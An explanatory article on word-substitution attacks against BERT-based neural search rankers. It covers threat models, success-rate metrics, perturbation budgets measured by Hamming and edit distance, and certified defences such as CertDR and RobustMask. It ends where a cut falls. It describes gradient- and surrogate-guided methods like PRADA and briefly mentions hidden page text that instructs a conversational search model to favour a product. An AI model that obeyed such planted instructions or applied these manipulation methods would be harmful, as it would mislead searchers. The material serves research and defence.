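# Word-substitution attacks on neural text rankers: threat model, perturbation budgets and meaning preservation

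## How neural rankers score text, and why authors try to move up

A neural ranker is a network that scores how relevant each document is to a search query, and the search system sorts the documents by that score. A word-substitution ranking attack changes a few words of a document so that the ranker places it higher. The attacker also wants the change to go unnoticed, so the edited document should mean the same to readers as the original. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named the attack and tested it with BERT as the ranker. BERT is a language model from Google that search researchers had widely adopted by then.

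Word-substitution attacks developed from search spam, which is almost as old as search engines, and from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a neural network to make mistakes. In a well-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too faintly for anyone to see, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon.

Suppose someone types the query "passport renewal time" into a search box, and the collection holds this passage of 20 words:

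> Renewing a passport usually takes six weeks by post. Paying for the fast service cuts the wait to one week.

The passage answers the query but shares only one word with it, "passport". It has "renewing" instead of "renewal", and "weeks", "wait" and "week" instead of "time". Its rank depends on how the search system treats these related words.

### A fast search, then a slower ranking

Running a large neural network over millions of documents for every query would take too long, so most systems work in stages. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the common arrangement, in which a fast first ranker such as BM25 picks the top documents from the whole collection and a slower model re-ranks only those.

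BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that counts exact word matches. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give a version that is equivalent to this one:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} w_t \cdot \frac{(k_1 + 1)\,n_t}{n_t + k_1 B}, \qquad B = (1 - b) + b\,\frac{\ell}{L}, \qquad w_t = \log \frac{N - m_t + 0.5}{m_t + 0.5}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* that the query and the document share. The weight *w_t* is large for rare words. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *m_t* is the number that contain *t*. The second factor grows with *n_t*, the number of times *t* occurs in the document, and shrinks, through *B*, as the document's length *ℓ* rises relative to the average length *L*. Engineers set the constants *k₁* and *b*. The second factor levels off quickly as *n_t* grows. With *k₁* at 1.2 and a document of average length, it is 1 for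 one occurrence, about 1.4 for two and about 1.8 for five, and it never reaches 2.2.

For the passport passage, the sum has a single term, "passport". Many systems first strip word endings (stemming), which would reduce "renewal" and "renewing" to the same stem and add a second match. "Time" would still contribute nothing. Researchers call this failure to match different words with related meanings the vocabulary mismatch problem. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a reader who searches for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers".

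The number of candidates passed to the neural ranker varies. Wu and colleagues re-ranked the top 100, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still uses 100 BM25 candidates, re-ranked to a final ten, in its worked example. Commercial engines use more stages. Pandu Nayak of Google described his company's pipeline at a US antitrust trial. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reports that the index first yields tens of thousands of pages, a set of signals cuts these to several hundred, and deep-learning models then adjust the scores. He said there were "maybe over a hundred" signals, including page quality and past clicks. An attack that fools a text ranker in a laboratory has therefore fooled only one part of such an engine.

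The first stage also limits what an attacker can safely change. Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* that every BM25 candidate must contain at least one query word. If an attacker replaced "passport" in the example, and the system did no stemming, the passage would lose its only match and never reach the neural ranker.

### Cross-encoders and dense retrievers

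The neural ranker in the second stage is usually a cross-encoder, a network that takes query and document together as one input. Nogueira and Cho introduced the BERT version in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019). The system joins query and passage into a single sequence, with a marker at the start and separators between the parts. BERT computes a vector for every item in the sequence, and each vector depends on all the other items, so the vector for "weeks" in the passage can depend on "time" in the query. A small final layer converts the starting marker's vector into a probability that the passage is relevant, which is used as the score.

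BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A short passage fits within this limit, but a full web page often does not, so the system must either cut the page short or score it in parts. If it cuts the page short, edits to the removed text cannot affect the score.

A dense retriever, also known as a bi-encoder, keeps the two texts apart. It turns the query into one vector and the document into another, and the score is their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them:

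$$s_{\text{cross}}(q,d) = g(q,d) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{dense}}(q,d) = E(q) \cdot E(d)$$

Here *g* stands for a full run of the network on the joined pair, and *E* for an encoder that handles one text at a time. As *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) explains, a dense retriever can compute all the document vectors in advance and answer a query by searching for the nearest ones. This makes it fast enough for the first stage, where it can replace or supplement BM25. The comparison is coarser, however, because the model reduces each text to a vector before comparing them, so it can't compare individual words in the query with those in the document.

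When an attacker edits a document, a dense retriever gives it a new vector, and scoring that vector against any query takes only a dot product. A cross-encoder stores no document vector, so the attacker must run the whole network again for each query of interest. The attacker's aim also differs between the two designs. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), separates attacks that bring a document into the candidate set from attacks that move a document already there, and it places word substitution among the attacks on re-rankers.

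Engineers now build both bi-encoders and cross-encoders on much larger language models than BERT, as *Matryoshka Re-Ranker* (2025) describes. The two designs have stayed the same. Pinterest's search team, for example, chose a cross-encoder over a bi-encoder in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025).

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before BERT processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, often in ways that don't follow their linguistic structure. Lin and colleagues report that "walking" stays whole, "biking" becomes "bi" and "king", and "adversarial" becomes four tokens. Changing one letter can turn a familiar token into several odd fragments, and attacks that use misspellings exploit this.

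Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. In the common "base" size of BERT, the list has 768 entries. The network adds numbers for the token's position and for the text it belongs to (query or document), then passes everything through 12 layers that mix information between tokens. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar, but not identical, embeddings. If an author changes "usually" to "normally" in the passport passage, a reader will hardly care, but the network receives different numbers, so its score will generally shift.

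A gradient measures how much. Write *s* for the score and *e_i* for the embedding of the *i*-th token. The gradient of *s* with respect to *e_i* is another list of 768 numbers, each giving the rate at which the score rises as one entry of the embedding rises. For a small shift Δ in the embedding,

$$s(e_i + \Delta) \approx s(e_i) + \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i} \cdot \Delta$$

Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows where changing the document would move the score most. Wu and colleagues rank tokens by the squared length of the gradient of their attack objective at each token.

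Text is made of whole words, and a slightly shifted embedding usually matches no word in the vocabulary. The attacker therefore has to find a real word that lies in roughly the right direction. That word may be too far away for the gradient's approximation to hold, so the attacker has to run the ranker again to check whether the substitution worked.

### Relevance labels and the test collections

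A relevance label is a grade that a person gives to a pair of query and document. The most careful labels in this field come from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST runs. In the passage task of its Deep Learning Track, assessors used four grades:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material.
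- 1, related: it seems to concern the query but does not answer it.
- 0, irrelevant.

The passport passage would probably earn a 3. The scale for whole documents is more lenient at grade 1, which covers any document with even a little relevant information. For measures that use yes-or-no judgments, TREC therefore counts grade 1 as relevant for documents but not for passages.

The texts come from MS MARCO, a collection Microsoft built around real questions from Bing's query logs. The track reused these texts in 2019 and 2020 and added new queries, each with many more labeled texts. The figures below combine average lengths from Wu and colleagues with counts from the 2019 overview and its successor, *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021).

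| Collection | Texts | Average length | Test queries | Human labels for those queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO passages | 8.84 million | 58 words | 6,980 | about one positive per query |
| MS MARCO documents | 3.21 million | 1,129 words | 5,193 | about one positive per query |
| TREC 2019 passages | as MS MARCO | as MS MARCO | 43 | 9,260 |
| TREC 2019 documents | as MS MARCO | as MS MARCO | 43 | 16,258 |
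| TREC 2020 passages | as MS MARCO | as MS MARCO | 54 | 11,386 |
| TREC 2020 documents | as MS MARCO | as MS MARCO | 45 | 9,098 |

Estimates of the average passage length vary, presumably because researchers count words differently. Nogueira and colleagues give 55 words, and *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) gives 73.1. The difference in length between passages and documents matters far more for attacks, because one changed word is about 1.7% of an average passage and less than 0.1% of an average document.

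MS MARCO's labels are sparse, which affects how to read attack results. An unlabelled text may still be relevant, as Lin and colleagues warn, because often nobody assessed it. Wu and colleagues drew their target documents from ranks 11 to 100, where most documents are unlabelled. They reasoned that they would seldom pick a relevant document because each query has only one, but this treats unlabelled documents as irrelevant. When an unlabelled document rises in the ranking, we can't tell from the labels whether it overtook better or worse answers.

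The TREC results explain why search companies wanted neural rankers. The organisers scored each system on its first ten results, giving more credit for higher grades and better positions. In 2019, the best system using a pretrained language model such as BERT beat the best traditional one by 29.4% on documents and 37.4% on passages. In 2020, the margins were 23% and 42%. The organisers suggested that neural methods have more to gain on passages because vocabulary mismatch is worse in short texts, though they also noted that participants had already practised on a public passage leaderboard.

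### Why authors try to move up

Searchers look mostly at the first few results, and clicks fall steeply further down. A higher rank can earn the page's owner money, and the search engine optimisation industry exists to raise pages' ranks. Liu and colleagues distinguish "white-hat" optimisation, which improves pages within the search engine's rules, from "black-hat" optimisation, which exploits loopholes.

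In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spam as any action that raises a page's ranking without improving its true value. By this definition, swapping synonyms purely to raise a page's ranking is spam. Spammers at the time used cruder methods. Search engines then scored text with methods related to BM25, which multiplied a word's share of the page by its rarity. In the paper's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of 40 documents, so it scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. A spammer cannot change how rare a word is across the web, but can repeat the word on the page. The paper calls this kind of text manipulation term spamming. It also included dumping whole dictionaries into a page to catch rare queries, weaving spam words into copied articles, and stitching together sentences from several sources.

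People and software can easily spot repetition. Google's current spam policy forbids "keyword stuffing", and Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2023 that John Mueller of Google considered the company good at ignoring it. The policy also lists copying pages and substituting synonyms as an abuse, so spam fighters are already familiar with word substitution. Those spammers swap words to pass off someone else's text as new, whereas a ranking attacker chooses each synonym for its effect on the score.

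That choice is worthwhile because neural rankers respond to more than the query's own words. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) compared the top-ranked passages from BERT and BM25. For about 96% of queries, BM25's passages had the higher frequency of query terms, and for about 86%, BERT's contained more words that were not in the query. But earlier studies reviewed in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) found that exact matches still play an important part, and stuffing a page with query terms can still lift it in a neural ranking.

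Replacing "usually" with "normally" in the passport passage leaves its BM25 score for "passport renewal time" unchanged, because the passage has the same length and the same single match. A cross-encoder, however, computes its score from every token, so the same swap can move the passage up or down. The spam detector that researchers most often use to test these attacks responds only to added query terms, according to Liu and colleagues, and this edit adds none.

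## What the attacker wants, knows and can test

Suppose the owner of the passport passage changes "usually" to "normally" and the ranker's score rises slightly. Whether this is a successful attack depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers mostly agree on what the attacker can do. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi et al., 2026) gives a typical version, in which the attacker can edit one page before the search engine indexes it but cannot influence the ranking model, the other pages or people's queries. Researchers differ much more on what counts as success and what the attacker knows.

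### A higher score, a better rank and a place in the top K

Write *d* for the original document, *d′* for the edited one and *s* for the ranker's score, and let rank 1 be the top of the list. Papers on these attacks use three conditions for success, often without separating them:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{higher score:} \quad & s(q,d') > s(q,d) \\ \text{better rank:} \quad & \text{Rank}(q,d') < \text{Rank}(q,d) \\ \text{top-}K\text{ entry:} \quad & \text{Rank}(q,d') \le K < \text{Rank}(q,d) \end{aligned}$$

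Imagine that six pages compete for "passport renewal time" and that searchers look only at the top three. The passport passage scores 0.50 and is fifth. The four pages above it score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.62, and the page below it scores 0.31. Three possible edits have these results:

| Edit | New score | New rank | Higher score? | Better rank? | In the top 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 5 | yes | no | no |
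| B | 0.70 | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0.89 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Only edit C brings the page any readers. If the ranker scores each document separately, every edit that reaches the top K also improves the rank, and every edit that improves the rank also raises the score. Some newer rankers give no separate scores. RankZephyr, a language model that Bigdeli and colleagues tested, reads 20 documents at a time and ranks them, so only the two conditions on rank apply to it.

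For an attack to succeed, Wu and colleagues require a better rank and a minimum similarity between the original and edited documents, measured by a sentence encoder. Bigdeli and colleagues require a rank of *k* or better. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues also argue for the top K, because most searchers look there. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call an edited document effective if its score rises at all, but the defence they propose offers certified top-K robustness, a proof that no edit within the budget can lift a document into the top K. A ranker could have this guarantee for every query even if every attack raised its document's score and so counted as effective.

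### What the success rate counts

The usual measure of these attacks is the success rate, which Wu and colleagues define as

$$\text{SR} = \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{i=1}^{N_q} \frac{\mathbb{I}\{\text{Rank}(q, d_i') < \text{Rank}(q, d_i)\}}{|Q| \cdot N_q}$$

*Q* is the set of test queries, *N_q* is the number of documents attacked for query *q*, and the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A move from rank 60 to rank 59 therefore counts the same as a move from rank 60 to rank 1.

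Wu and colleagues used their method, PRADA, to attack nine documents for each of 200 queries. Its success rate was 96.7% on MS MARCO documents and 91.4% on passages, but this counts any rise in rank, however small. Bigdeli and colleagues later ran PRADA on passages against a different ranker, a small cross-encoder called MiniLM, and measured how far the passages moved. Among those that started at ranks 51 to 100, 59.8% rose, but only 1.2% reached the top 10. The average gain was 13.4 places. The success rate was higher, at 74.3%, among passages that started at ranks 996 to 1,000, but none reached even the top 50, so users were still unlikely to see them.

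An attack can also raise many passages while the average passage falls. PAT, from *Order-Disorder* (2022), inserts a short string of trigger words into a document. In tests by Bigdeli and colleagues, it raised 46.8% of the passages that started at ranks 51 to 100, but the average passage fell by 3.3 places. When the same team gave PRADA's edited passages to RankZephyr, 25.4% rose, 0.3% reached the top 10, and the average passage fell by 1.6 places.

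The 2024 survey lists other measures that fill this gap: the average number of places gained, the share of documents that reach the top K, and the normalised ranking shift, which divides the places gained by the original rank. On the last measure, a move from 60 to 59 scores 1.7% and a move from 60 to 6 scores 90%. The top-K share is the most informative measure for an attacker who wants readers.

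### Where the target documents start

The success rate also depends on which documents the researchers choose to attack. Wu and colleagues picked one document at random from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100. They left out the top ten because those documents need little promotion, and their first retrieval stage supplied no candidates beyond rank 100.

Documents in the middle of this range seem to be the easiest to move. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) attacked two rankers, one based on BERT and one on T5 (another pretrained language model), by inserting or substituting a single word close in meaning to the query as a whole. They calculated the success rate for each block of ten ranks and found it was highest at roughly ranks 40 to 80. They suggest, but did not test, that documents near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near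 the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help.

PRADA showed a similar pattern with many more substitutions. On MS MARCO documents, its success rate was 84.5% at ranks 11–20 and 87.5% at ranks 91–100, both below the overall 96.7%. The results of Bigdeli and colleagues fit less well, since PRADA succeeded more often at ranks 996–1,000 than at ranks 51–100. Scores may be so close at the bottom of a long list that a tiny gain moves a document above many others. But the difference reversed on three of the four other rankers that scored the same edited passages, so the pattern may not hold for longer lists.

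"Easiest to move" here means easiest to move to any better rank. In the strongest version of the one-word attack, which used the ranker's gradients, documents gained about 13 places on average against the BERT ranker on the TREC 2019 queries. Such a gain would move a document from rank 60 to 47, where few searchers would see it. Karmakar and colleagues point out that it can still matter in a system with several stages. If the next stage receives only the top 50, for example, the document now reaches that stage and can be ranked again.

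### One page, many queries

So far the attacker has had a single query in mind. A shoe shop, however, wants visitors who type "shoes for running" as well as those who type "hiking shoe". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, therefore define an attack on a whole group of queries about one topic. The attacker makes one edited version of the page, and it succeeds at level α if its rank improves for at least that share of the group:

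$$\frac{|\{q \in Q : \text{Rank}(q,d') < \text{Rank}(q,d)\}|}{|Q|} \ge \alpha$$

In this formula, *Q* is a group of 20 queries. The team built 200 such groups, each with one query from MS MARCO and 19 similar ones from a large search log. For each group, they attacked ten documents with an average rank between 95 and 100. The word-substitution methods could each replace 50 words, in documents that averaged 408 words.

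| Method | Better rank for at least half the queries | For at least three quarters | For all | Average places gained | Reached the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query words pasted over part of the text | 88.6% | 74.7% | 18.6% | 18.6 | 0.8% |
| PRADA, adapted to groups | 86.0% | 72.4% | 15.3% | 16.9 | 0.4% |
| The team's own method | 93.6% | 89.2% | 40.1% | 27.8 | 1.5% |

The method learns by trial and error which word to replace with a synonym next. It did much better than PRADA when the edit had to work for every query, but the average document still reached only about rank 70. The team trained and tested the method on the same groups, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new topic.

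### What the attacker can see

Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box:** the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate its gradients.
- **Score-based black-box:** the attacker can submit queries and see each document's relevance score, but nothing inside the model.
- **Decision-based black-box:** the attacker sees only the order of the results, usually only part of the list.

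In the invented passport list, an attacker who sees scores can tell that edit A raised the passage from 0.50 to 0.58 and can build on it. If the attacker sees only ranks, edit A seems to have failed, because the passage is still fifth. Attackers with decision-based access therefore often train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target ranker, and use its gradients instead.

A good surrogate can make up for most of the missing access. When Liu and colleagues gave their topic-wide attack full access to the ranker, the share of documents that rose for every query in the group went from 40.1% to only 40.8%. But the surrogate and the target were both versions of BERT. Bigdeli and colleagues warn that surrogates become less useful as they differ more from the target in architecture or training data, and an outsider can't easily check how similar the two are.

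Most studies assume decision-based access, since commercial engines publish neither their models nor their scores. White-box access is plausible for a smaller site that uses a public model. Anyone can download the five rankers that Bigdeli and colleagues attacked, so an attacker who knew which one a site used could run their own copy.

### What a test costs

The attacker has a limited budget for testing how the ranker responds, as well as for changing words. Most papers call these tests "queries", which is easy to confuse with the searches that people type. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) argues for keeping the number of tests low because each one may cost money and may expose the attacker.

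PRADA uses tests in two ways. It first collects ranked lists for all of MS MARCO's several thousand test queries to train its surrogate. Then it tries its substitutions one at a time on the target ranker and keeps only those that improve the rank. This takes up to 50 tests for a document and 20 for a passage, including the tests of rejected substitutions.

Research on other kinds of model often states how many tests the attacker may run. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) compares word-substitution attacks on text classifiers with limits from 0 to 2,500 tests. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), the attacker tries to put chosen images in a particular order in image search results. With 1,000 tests allowed per attempt, 106 of 1,000 attempts produced exactly the desired order, after 226 tests on average. Wu and colleagues measured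 success, the share of words changed and similarity, but not the number of tests.

Bigdeli and colleagues criticise attacks that need continuous access to the ranker, because real services limit and charge for requests. They say their method, CRAFT, needs the ranker only during training. Yet in their procedure for attacking a new page, the ranker scores every candidate sentence at every possible position, and CRAFT keeps the best result. CRAFT's results therefore also depend on testing each edit on the target ranker.

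### How realistic this is for a live search engine

PRADA uses the ranker both to collect ranked lists of existing pages and to test edits, and on a live engine the second is much harder. Anyone can collect the lists by searching, within whatever limits the engine sets. Testing an edit in a laboratory takes one more run of the model, but on a live engine the attacker must publish the edit, wait for the engine to crawl the page again, and then look up the new rank. If the engine crawled the page once a day, 50 tests in sequence would take about seven weeks.

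The attacker must also be able to see the page in the results. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier papers for assuming that the attacker can see as many as 1,000 candidates. It studies systems that retrieve documents for a language model to read, which typically return only five to ten. If a page is at rank 60 and only ten results are visible, the attacker can't distinguish an edit that lifts it to 40 from one that lifts it to 12, and a method that keeps only visible improvements would keep neither. This limit is less strict on a web search engine that lets people page through further results.

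Meanwhile, the engine changes. Liu and colleagues simulated this for their topic-wide attack by updating the ranker four times:

- When they added new documents at each update, the attack did about as well as before, with 40.9% of the target documents rising for every query in the group.
- When they removed documents, leaving fewer competitors, the figure rose to 57.3%.
- When they treated any document that had jumped more than 20 places as suspicious and retrained the ranker to mark it down, the figure fell to 12.8%. PRADA's fell from 15.3% to 6.2%.

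The retraining was effective even though the attackers could adapt after each update. A real search engine would have to tell attacked pages from pages that rose because their owners had improved them, which this simulation did not require.

None of these word-substitution studies tested a live web search engine, which Wu and colleagues left to future work. The closest evidence comes from a different attack. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), researchers put product pages online with added text meant to make a language model favour the product. They couldn't get programmatic access to Perplexity's full search tool, which answers in prose, so they queried one of the company's models with web access instead. The added text generally raised the product's ranking substantially. This result makes it plausible that a live system will pick up a manipulated page and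 respond to it, but it provides little evidence about whether synonym substitutions would work.

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker has decision-based access to a large commercial search engine, but not that they can run dozens of quick tests while the ranker stays unchanged. Published success rates are probably closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could achieve against such an engine. The assumptions are more realistic when the attacker can run the ranker privately or has found a close substitute.

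### How this differs from related attacks

A classifier labels each text independently, for example as a positive or negative film review, and an attack succeeds when it makes the label wrong. A ranking attack succeeds when the document passes its competitors, so the same edit, with the same gain in score, can work in one list and fail in another where the next document is further ahead. The new rank isn't necessarily wrong, since the document may have deserved a higher rank before the edit.

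**Misspelled queries.** Someone who types "pasport renewl time" may get poor results, but that person is not an attacker, and the documents haven't changed. The 2024 survey treats variation in query quality as a question of how well a model handles data unlike its training data. It also describes an attack in which the attacker adds ungrammatical documents to the collection, and a compromised retrieval model returns them when a query contains grammatical errors.

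**Planting new documents.** In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds documents to the collection instead of editing existing ones. A new document has no earlier version, so there is no original meaning to preserve and there are no changed words to count. SentAttack is a borderline case because it starts from an existing document but attaches an entire second document on the query's subject before replacing words with synonyms. Wei and colleagues therefore do not require that the change go unnoticed by readers.

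**Instructions to a language model.** When a language model reads the retrieved pages and writes an answer, an attacker can add text to a page telling the model to recommend a certain product. This works because the model tends to follow instructions, and the added text can look quite unlike the rest of the page. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* notes that existing search-optimisation tricks can hide such text from human visitors, for instance by placing it outside the visible window. With synonym substitution, readers can see every changed word, so the attacker has to rely on them finding nothing odd.

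## The perturbation budget and Hamming distance

The fewer words an attacker changes, the less there is for a reader to notice. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the most change that the attacker may make to a document. They usually measure the change by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two word sequences of equal length differ. For a document *d* with the words *w₁* to *w_M* and an edited version *d′* with the words *w′₁* to *w′_M*, it is

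$$H(d,d') = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{w_i \neq w'_i\}$$

𝕀 is the indicator used in the success rate. If the attacker changes "usually" to "normally" in the passport passage, only the fourth position differs, so the distance is 1. Also changing "fast" to "quick" makes it 2. If the attacker then replaces "normally" with "generally", the distance is still 2, because the formula compares only the original and final versions.

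### Absolute and relative budgets

An absolute budget *R* is a number of words, and a relative budget δ is a share of the document's *M* words. Each defines a set of documents that the attacker may produce:

$$S_R(d) = \{d' : H(d,d') \le R\} \qquad\qquad S_\delta(d) = \{d' : H(d,d') \le \delta M\}$$

One word is 5% of the passport passage, so *R* = 1 and δ = 0.05 allow the same edits there. In longer texts, the relative budget can allow more edits. With δ = 0.05, the attacker can change two words in an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words (5% is 2.9, and the attacker can't change part of a word) and 56 in an average document of 1,129 words. In very short texts, a relative budget can rule out all edits. With δ = 0.04, the attacker could not change any word of the passport passage.

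Liu and colleagues define the attacks that RobustMask should withstand by an absolute budget. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a relative budget for their defence, CertDR, and also require every new word to come from a list of synonyms for the old one. Some papers mix the two kinds of budget. In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define the attack with a relative budget but allow up to 20 substitutions per passage in their experiments. Twenty substitutions would change 34% of the words in an average passage and could replace every word of the passport passage.

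### How many documents a budget allows

Suppose every word has *s* acceptable alternatives. To change exactly *r* words, the attacker chooses *r* of the *M* positions and then one of *s* alternatives at each. The number of documents within the budget, including the original, is therefore

$$|S_R(d)| = \sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{M}{r} s^r$$

For an average passage of 58 words, with 20 alternatives per word and a budget of three changes, the sum is:

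| Words changed | Ways to choose the positions | Ways to choose the new words | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 58 | 20 | 1,160 |
| 2 | 1,653 | 400 | 661,200 |
| 3 | 30,856 | 8,000 | 246,848,000 |
| **Up to 3** | | | **247,510,361** |

The same budget allows 9,196,401 versions of the passport passage. The true number would be lower, because words such as "the" and "by" have few synonyms or none. If 12 of the passage's 20 words had 20 alternatives each and the rest had none, there would be 1,786,641 versions.

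Looser rules make the set far larger. RobustMask's definition lets the attacker use any word as a replacement, so with 30,000 words to choose from, three changes to a 58-word passage give about 8 × 10¹⁷ documents. CertDR mainly considers the worst case, δ = 1, in which the attacker may replace every word with a synonym. The sum then simplifies to (1 + *s*)^*M*, which is about 5 × 10⁷⁶ for 58 words with 20 synonyms each.

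A computer that scored 1,000 passages a second would need almost three days to check the 247,510,361 versions in the table. An attacker doesn't have to check them all, because one good version is enough. PRADA, the attack by Wu and colleagues, narrows the search in steps:

1. It uses the surrogate's gradients to pick the 20 most influential tokens of a passage. With 20 synonyms each, that leaves up to 21²⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶.
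2. It picks one synonym for each token, the one that lies closest to the direction in which the gradients point. Now each token can only stay or change, which leaves 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.
3. It tests these substitutions one at a time, so 20 tests are enough.

This is a greedy search, since it fixes each choice before moving to the next. It is fast, but it can miss a pair of substitutions that help only in combination, because it drops the first if that substitution doesn't help on its own.

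Other attacks search more widely. *One word at a time* (Raval and Verma, 2020) keeps 500 candidate edits and improves them over 100 rounds by recombining them at random, which takes about 50,000 runs of the ranker per document. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker change words, phrases and sentences in the same document, which further multiplies the possible edits. It trains a model by trial and error to choose the edits one after another.

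A defender has the harder task, because proving that no edit within the budget can bring a document into the top ten means ruling out every allowed version of every document below rank ten. With 100 candidates, checking the 90 lower-ranked documents at 1,000 passages a second would take more than eight months for one query. A failed attack isn't proof, because a different search might have found a version that works. CertDR and RobustMask avoid checking every version by averaging the ranker's scores over random variations of each document and calculating how far any allowed edit could move that average.

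### Equal distances, unequal changes

Hamming distance depends only on whether each word changed, not on how much. The following table gives the Hamming distance for five edits of the passport passage, along with a word-level and a character-level measure that also count insertions and deletions.

| Edit | Hamming distance | Edit distance in words | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
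| "passport" becomes "pasport" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "usually" becomes "normally" | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "fast" becomes "slow" | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "six" becomes "two" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "time" goes in front, and the last word goes | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The first four edits are a typo, a synonym, an antonym and a false fact, and all four use the same share of a word budget. A one-word budget would therefore let an attacker falsely tell readers that renewal takes two weeks. Counting characters instead distinguishes the typo from the other three edits, but the false fact then uses less of the budget than the synonym.

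Raval and Verma recognised this problem early, pointing out that an attacker who changes only a few words may still change them significantly. Their attack pushes relevant documents down the list by changing at most one, three or five words. They therefore also tested a version with a penalty for the distance in meaning between each old word and its replacement, as measured by word vectors. The penalty weakened the attack even when only one word was changed, which shows that two attacks with the same Hamming budget can differ greatly in strength. In tests on MS MARCO passages with a neural ranker called Duet, an average of 8.1 non-relevant passages overtook the target without the penalty, and 0.4 with it. With another ranker, KNRM, the average fell from 11.5 to 6.2.

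Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, tried to keep their edits inconspicuous only by limiting the number of tokens changed. They allowed at most 20 added or replaced tokens, and only three or five in their main tests, but the search could pick any token in BERT's vocabulary. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" were among the tokens it chose most often to promote documents, for many different queries. The authors acknowledge that the edited text reads less naturally than text with synonyms. A single "tornadoes" in a passage about passports would probably be more conspicuous than several well-chosen synonyms.

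The position of an edit also affects the ranker, although Hamming distance does not account for it. Wang and colleagues placed five tokens at the start, middle or end of long web documents, at random positions, and at the positions with the largest and smallest gradients. Edits at the start moved documents much further than edits anywhere else. Even one token there moved a document by 46 places on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT rankers give more weight to a document's opening words, but they did not test this.

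A relative budget allows more change in long documents than its percentage implies. A 5% budget allows 56 word substitutions in a 1,129-word document. If the ranker reads only the first 400 words, the attacker can make all 56 substitutions there and change 14% of the words that affect the score.

### Insertions and edit distance

The last row of the table shows a different problem. Suppose the attacker puts the query word "time" in front of the passport passage and drops the final "week" to keep the length at 20:

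> Time renewing a passport usually takes six weeks by post. Paying for the fast service cuts the wait to one.

Nineteen of the original words remain in the same order, but each has moved one place to the right. Position 1 now holds "time" instead of "renewing", and position 2 holds "renewing" instead of "a". All 20 positions differ, so the Hamming distance is 20, the same as if the attacker had written an entirely new passage. If the attacker had kept "week", the passage would have 21 words and the Hamming distance would be undefined.

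Edit distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, here one insertion and one deletion. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), a study of text classifiers, uses edit distance because a guarantee that covers only substitutions does not apply to a text with even one inserted word.

The distinction affects the evidence for RobustMask. Liu and colleagues tested their defence against PRADA, which replaces words in place, but also against attacks that insert a trigger, such as a string of query words. For those, they put the trigger at the start of the passage, cut the same length of text from the end, and described the result as word replacement. They also limited the attack's content to 5% of the text. The edit with "time" follows this recipe exactly, and there are three ways to measure its size:

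- The new word makes up 5% of the passage.
- The edit distance is 2, or 10% of the passage's length.
- The Hamming distance is 20, or 100%.

Only the first figure is within the limit. RobustMask's guarantee uses the third, since its proof covers documents within a given Hamming distance of the original. A guarantee for 5% of the words would therefore not have covered the attacks with inserted triggers, though the tests do show how well the defence worked against them in practice. The team could have kept the attacks within the definition by overwriting the first words of each passage. When Wu and colleagues compared PRADA with keyword stuffing, they similarly picked a random starting point and wrote query terms over the words that followed.

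### Other ways to limit the attacker

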